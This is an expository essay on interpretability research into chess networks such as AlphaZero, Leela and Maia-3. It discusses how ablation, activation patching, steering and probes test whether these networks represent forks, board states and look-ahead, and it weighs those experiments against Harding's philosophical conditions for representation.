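Even if the players learned something specific from the prototypes, it may not have been AlphaZero's concept. In one example, AlphaZero puts a bishop on g5 to provoke a black pawn into advancing to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had wanted to play the bishop directly to e3. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is weaker, and in one line AlphaZero can safely give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare for pushing a pawn in front of its own king.

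The grandmaster who studied these positions solved none of the first four for this concept and two of the second four. But Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics and the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's pieces and restrict the opponent's. A player could have found some of the new moves after learning either that description or only "provoke a weakness before retreating".

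Schut and colleagues also looked for links between their concepts and familiar ones, and found that this concept was related to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. However, their map of relations contains 29% of all possible links between concepts, so a link to "space" doesn't narrow down the concept's meaning much.

The same problem would arise with a beginner who had seen a knight on c7 fork king and rook four times but had never been told the word "fork". The beginner might have learned to look for forks, for knight checks that win something, or just for knights on c7. Testing the beginner on a fifth knight fork on c7 would not show which, but testing on a pawn that attacks two rooks would. The grandmasters' test was like the fifth knight fork, because Schut and colleagues had selected its positions in the same way as the first ones.

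A better test would use pairs of positions that AlphaZero's direction and the player's description classify differently. If the player had learned to "provoke a weakness before retreating", researchers could look for positions where this advice applies but the score v · z is higher for another plan. A player who chose the higher-scoring plan would have learned something closer to AlphaZero's concept, while a player who followed the advice would have formed a different concept from the same examples.

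Even if a player and the network agreed about every position, they would still differ. One grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 "serves as a hook" for White's pawns to attack, then compared Black's possible replies. The grandmaster was reasoning with the idea and combining it with others, which is much of what philosophers mean by having a concept. The experiment provides no evidence that AlphaZero can do the same with the direction v. The players received only positions and moves that Schut and colleagues had selected using v, so they could have formed a concept in the philosophical sense from something that is a concept in the network only in the interpretability sense.

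## Changing a network's activations to test what it uses

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them partway through a forward pass, letting the remaining layers run as usual, and comparing the new output with the original.

Ablation removes something, for example by setting some activations to zero. If the network then stops favouring a good move, it needed what was there. Activation patching replaces activations with those from another position. Researchers usually pick two positions that differ in one detail, such as where the black queen stands, and copy the activations for one square and one layer from one run into the other. Whatever the positions have in common stays in place, so a change in the output must come from the difference between them. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations:

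x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction and α is the strength, which can be negative.

Ablation tests whether the network needs a signal, and steering tests whether the signal is enough to change the move. Patching can test either, depending on which position supplies the activations.

### Removing and inserting a fork

With White's king on g1 and knight on b5, Black's king on e8 and rook on a8, and White to move, the knight can fork the king and rook by jumping to c7. Suppose researchers have used a probe to find a direction in a middle layer that is strong when a knight can jump to a fork and weak when it can't. If the network uses that direction to choose its move, removing it should lower the probability of the jump to c7.

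Which moves gain or lose probability also matters. From b5 the knight can give check on d6 as well as c7, but on d6 it doesn't attack the rook. If the direction carried information about forks, removing it should make c7 about as attractive as d6. If both checks lose probability, the direction probably had more to do with checks. If all six knight moves lose probability, it probably had more to do with knights. If the policy becomes almost random, the edit has probably just damaged the network.

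In the opposite test, the black rook is moved to h8, so that a knight on c7 would attack only the king. Adding the direction should make the knight's move to c7 more probable. But a direction that meant only "play the knight to c7" would pass both this test and the previous one.

Researchers could run a better test by looking for other consequences of a fork. In a position with the knight on c7, the rook still on h8 and Black to move, they could add whatever direction normally marks a fork already on the board. If later layers treat it as a fork, the network's estimate of Black's chances should fall, although the rook is in no danger. A signal that only made the network favor the jump to c7 could not explain this drop, because White has already played that move.

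### Editing an internal chessboard

This kind of edit has worked most clearly on a network's representation of where the pieces are. The first success was with the language model that had learned to predict moves in Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained it without the rules or a picture of the board. When they edited its activations to change a disc, the model played moves that were legal on the altered board. These results came from artificial games, and later researchers had little success with a model trained on games between people.

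Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the earlier model had seen too few human games, about 133,000. He trained models to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games. The larger, 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes on it identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained model.

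Karvonen then deleted pieces from the model's internal board. In one example, the model was about to push a white pawn from c2 to c3. He took the direction that the probe used for "my pawn on c2" and subtracted it from the activations in several layers, leaving the written moves alone. He did this in 5,000 positions, always deleting the piece that the model intended to move, and sampled five moves from each:

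| 16-layer model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The fall from 99.9% to 85.4% is also evidence, because some of the new moves were possible only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the square where the pawn still stood. So the model was treating the piece's square as empty, not just avoiding a piece that the edit had made unattractive.

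How well the edit worked depended on the layer. In a smaller model with eight layers, changing layer 5 alone produced legal moves for the altered board 85.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% for layer 1 alone and 42.5% for layer 8 alone. This makes sense if the model works out the board in the early layers and has already used much of that information by the last.

Karvonen measured only whether moves were legal. The jump to c7 is legal whether or not a black queen guards the square from d8, so his results don't show whether the model can detect that a fork is safe. To test that with the same method, researchers could delete the queen from the model's internal board and see whether the jump becomes more probable. If it did, the model would be using its internal board to assess tactics.

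### Looking ahead inside Leela

A network might also find the jump to c7 by looking ahead to the capture on a8, without any signal for forks. Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela does anything like this or relies on rules of thumb, such as playing knight forks because of their geometry.

Jenner and his colleagues used a Leela transformer with 15 layers and tested its policy without search. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and discarded those that a much smaller Leela network could solve, since a rule of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that the large network got wrong, because they would not have known which line of play to look for. They kept only puzzles where the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. As Jenner explains in AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), if the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move might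 depend on which one the opponent chose. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the "third move" is the player's own second move. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network considers the mate before choosing the knight move, it might store something about the rook's move on h4.

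To test this with patching, the researchers made a slightly altered version of each puzzle. A program generated several hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept those that spoiled the best move according to the large network's evaluation but had little effect on the small network's. These changes were meant to be ones that a shallow rule would miss. They then copied activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

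The effect of a patch is the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

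A transformer's attention layers consist of heads, each of which moves information between squares in its own pattern. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. For each position, this head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for the third-move and first-move squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

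Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When a rook made the third move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square it moved to, except back to the square it came from. The network could still evaluate the move, but these heads could no longer compute what the rook would do next. In 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this kind of edit reduced the log odds by at least 1.5. Editing the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

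Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It reached 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. Together with the interventions, this result is strong evidence that Leela represents the third move and uses it to choose the first one.

However, the puzzles were unusual because in 83% of them the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the player sacrificed a piece and the opponent took it. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles, where the special weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The study also followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly between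 positions.

The jump to c7 would probably not have survived the selection, because the small network would find it too easily. Patching a8 would not show how Leela finds it either. The third move lands on a8, where the forked rook already stands, so the patch could disrupt either looking ahead or recognising the geometry. The experiment with the movement heads is more useful. Stopping the knight heads from carrying information out of a8, except to c7, would leave the geometry of the fork intact and interfere only with what the knight could do after taking the rook, such as escaping through b6. If the network recognised forks purely by their geometry, this should make little difference.

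### When later layers override the right move

A network can look ahead to a winning line and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) read a policy from each layer of the same Leela network by removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the network's output stage. The policies became steadily more sensible, and their Elo rating rose from 351 at the input to 2268 for the full network.

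But the full network sometimes missed a solution that an earlier layer had preferred. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using the same kind of filtering as Jenner and colleagues. About 46% of the solutions ended in checkmate. Most began with a check, and 87% involved a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move instead in 68% of cases.

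An early layer might favour the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. In one puzzle, removing the special attention weight in layer 12 reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead still influenced the network's output, but not enough to make it play the correct move.

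To find out what the later layers preferred, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's policy would change various scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation:

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(s′) − c(s))

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, c is a score such as king safety, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 20. Its Δc is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so on average it favours moves that make the king slightly less safe. In Leela, the early and middle layers tended to favour moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

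Sandmann and colleagues then used steering to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats. Steering just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Steering by the same amount in random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. But on the larger set, with the same steering, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so the steering must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found. It may simply make the network more likely to play risky moves, which helps because so many of the puzzles require a sacrifice.

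The measure also doesn't establish that Leela represents king safety or threats. It uses formulas from another program to describe the moves a layer favors, and the steering direction is whatever changes which moves the layer favors. A person who always drives on quiet roads may be avoiding accidents or may dislike noise, and we couldn't tell which from a list of the roads.

Forgotten puzzles make it harder to draw conclusions from bad moves. If Leela fails to play a fork, it may have missed the fork, or it may have found it and chosen a safer move. Its two outputs can also favor different moves. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the policy chose.

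### A head for forks, or for good knight moves

Litman ran the experiments closest to removing a fork signal on Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 1* reports that the knight move that creates a fork suddenly becomes readable as a likely move after the attention part of layer 5. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, Litman removed the attention heads in that layer one at a time. Removing head 5 stopped the fork from being the network's top choice in 62 of 100 positions, while removing any other head did so in at most 11.

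The network gives every move a raw score, called a logit, then converts the scores to probabilities. Removing head 5 reduced the fork's score by 2.94 on average, which divides its odds by about 19 if the other scores stay the same. At this stage it seemed that head 5 might detect forks.

Litman also wanted to know whether the network treats a fork of king and queen as more than two attacks. He compared each fork with versions of the position in which the knight attacked only the king, only the queen or neither, and calculated

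I = fork − king only − queen only + neither

where each term is the score of the same knight move. If I is zero, the two attacks simply add up. It was close to zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. Litman concludes that the network mostly assembles forks from their parts.

The rise at the end may matter more than this suggests. An attack on a queen usually wins nothing by itself, because the queen can move away, and a check usually wins nothing either, but together they win the queen. A network that evaluates forks correctly should therefore score a fork higher than the check and the attack added together. An increase of 1.5 multiplies a move's odds by about 4.5. But the increase could come from a signal for forks or from looking ahead to the capture.

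The fork-detector interpretation failed when Litman tried other moves. According to *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, removing head 5 changed the score of pawn forks of king and queen by only 0.10, and in the wrong direction. It had large effects on knight moves that forked nothing:

| Knight move | Average change in score after removing head 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Good, with a new attack | −0.67 |
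| Good, with no new attack | −0.30 |
| Bad, with a new attack | +0.27 |
| Bad, with no new attack | +0.78 |

A negative number means the head had been supporting the move, and a positive number means the head had been suppressing it. Litman now describes the head as a "knight move auditor", which supports knight moves that make real threats and suppresses pointless ones.

Part of this pattern comes from how he chose the moves. A "good" move was the one the network scored highest, and a "bad" move was one it scored low. Any head that affects the scores will tend to have raised them for the top moves and lowered them for the bottom ones. The selection of moves doesn't explain why the head treats attacking moves differently from quiet ones, or why it doesn't respond to pawn forks. The pawn result alone is enough to reject the idea that head 5 detects forks in general.

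The most serious problem with inferring what a signal means from its effect on a move is that different concepts can apply to the same move. In human games, a knight fork of king and queen is nearly always an excellent knight move, so a signal for the fork and a signal for excellent knight moves would both pass the removal test. Only the comparisons with other forks and other knight moves could tell the two signals apart.

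### More skill, deeper layers

Litman's September 2026 study asked where in Maia-3 this work happens and whether the answer depends on how well the network plays. Maia-3 receives a player's Elo rating as part of its input, so he could make it imitate a beginner or an expert without changing any of its parameters. He used a version with eight layers of 16 heads each. At every hundred points from 700 to 2500, he removed each head in turn and recorded how much the score of a forking move changed. He then calculated an average layer, counting each head in proportion to its effect:

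centre = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre for knight forks moved 0.88 layers deeper, and the centres for pawn, bishop and rook forks moved between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper. For all four pieces, the centre moved deeper at each of the 18 steps.

Other moves, even blunders, also shifted, but by less. For blunders by knights, the shift was about 0.32 layers. These blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so rising probability alone doesn't explain the shift. Deeper layers don't seem to correspond to looking further ahead, since the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

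Litman traced much of the shift for knight forks to two heads, in layers 5 and 7. Their effects grew fourfold to eightfold as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total. A head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect on forks by all four pieces. In a picture of one position, the head in layer 5 seemed to link valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. In the position with the knight on b5, such a head would link e8 and a8 to c7.

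That would be much closer to a fork signal than anything in the earlier experiments, but a picture of one position is weak evidence, as the mistake about head 5 showed. The head in layer 2 could be part of something that different kinds of fork share, or it might only locate valuable pieces, which would be useful for many other moves.

Litman also compared knight forks with their parts. The centre moved 0.86 layers for forks, 0.40 for checks alone and 0.34 for attacks on the queen alone. He notes that the shift for forks is larger than the sum of the other two, which would fit a fork feature that is more than its parts. However, these are changes in averages, and they need not add up even if the network only combines two attacks. The study is better evidence about where the network computes forks than about how it represents them.

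### Harding's conditions for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes judging such experiments by three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. She treats these conditions as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as a complete definition.

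A successful probe is enough for the information condition, but showing that the network uses the information also requires an edit to its activations. The edit must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, leave probes for other properties almost unchanged, and make the output worse "in an expected way". For example, removing a fork signal should remove the fork's contribution to the network's preference for c7 over d6, without removing information about how knights move.

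To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with a mistake the network has made. Suppose it plays the knight to c7 when the rook is on h8, and probes on its activations wrongly indicate a fork. The researchers change the activations so that the probes indicate no fork, again without changing other information. If the network then chooses a better move, Harding would say that the original activations misrepresented the position.

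Changing activations can help with the disjunction problem, the difficulty of telling whether a signal means "fork" and is sometimes wrong or just means "fork or near-fork". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that a state's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. If later layers respond to the signal as if a piece were about to be lost, that is evidence that the signal means "fork".

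The studies meet Harding's conditions to different degrees:

| What the activations might represent | Information | Use | Possible misrepresentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces on the language model's internal board | Yes | Yes, though edits also affect other pieces | Partly, since edits lead to moves that fit a false board |
| The third move, in puzzles that Leela solves | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
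| The third move, in forgotten puzzles | Yes | Yes, with smaller effects | Not shown, since the right move was represented |
| Knight forks in Maia-3 | No probe for forks | Not shown separately from other good knight moves | Not tested |

Karvonen's model comes closest to meeting all three conditions. To show that it meets them all, he would need to find an illegal move that the model makes without intervention, check whether its internal board is wrong, and see whether correcting the board corrects the move. The forgotten puzzles are a different kind of failure, because steering improved the network's moves by changing its preferences rather than by correcting a false representation.

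Lin and colleagues did something like the insertion test on Leela. They copied a feature for squares that Black's rook defends onto h7, which made the mating capture there much less probable. The edit also switched off several later features connected with attacking h7, and caused a 31.5% drop in one for squares where the queen can give mate. Both the move probabilities and the later features therefore changed as if the pawn on h7 were defended. A test for forks should look for this sort of evidence. But this was one position, and the researchers supplied the false signal.

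*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the misrepresentation condition, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success at a task. A crude fork alarm could be an example if later layers compensated for its mistakes. Correcting a false alarm might then make no difference to the move, so Harding's test would miss the misrepresentation. The paper also objects to making representation depend on a particular task, because this makes claims about what a network represents less general. This second objection matters less if researchers are asking only about chess.

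### Unnatural activations and backup routes

Edits can produce combinations of activations that never occur in a normal pass, so the network's response may be weak evidence of how it usually works. Karvonen found that steering too strongly made his model produce illegal moves and random characters. Even his successful edits blurred the positions of other pawns.

Lin and colleagues' results for the white bishop that supports the mating capture have this problem. Blocking the information about the bishop lowered the probability of the capture by only about five percentage points, while a stronger edit lowered it to 0.7%. The stronger edit removed what the features contributed and also added the same amount in the opposite direction. This may have created a state that never occurs in play, so the smaller effect is more trustworthy.

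Patching is safer in this respect because every activation comes from a real position. The combination can still be unnatural, since one square's activations come from one position and those of the other 63 squares come from another. Comparing an edit with random edits of the same size, as Sandmann and colleagues did, helps to rule out general damage, but not an unusual side effect of the chosen direction.

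An edit can also have too little effect because the network can reach the same answer another way. Lin and colleagues found features with similar functions in several layers of Leela, and removing any one of them usually made little difference. If a network detected forks in two places, removing either might leave the move to c7 as probable as before, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the signal they removed.

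This limits what we can infer from Litman's results on pawn forks. The head that mattered for knight forks did not matter for pawn forks, but no other single head stood out either. The network could have a general signal for forks, spread across several heads that can make up for each other's loss.

Researchers can look for backup routes by removing several components at once, but larger edits are more likely to produce unnatural activations. A compromise is to patch all the suspected components together with activations from a matched position. For the jump to c7, that could be the position with the rook on h8, where the knight can still give check from c7 but can't fork anything. Researchers would also have to patch the same components between two positions without forks, to see how much the patching itself disturbs the network.
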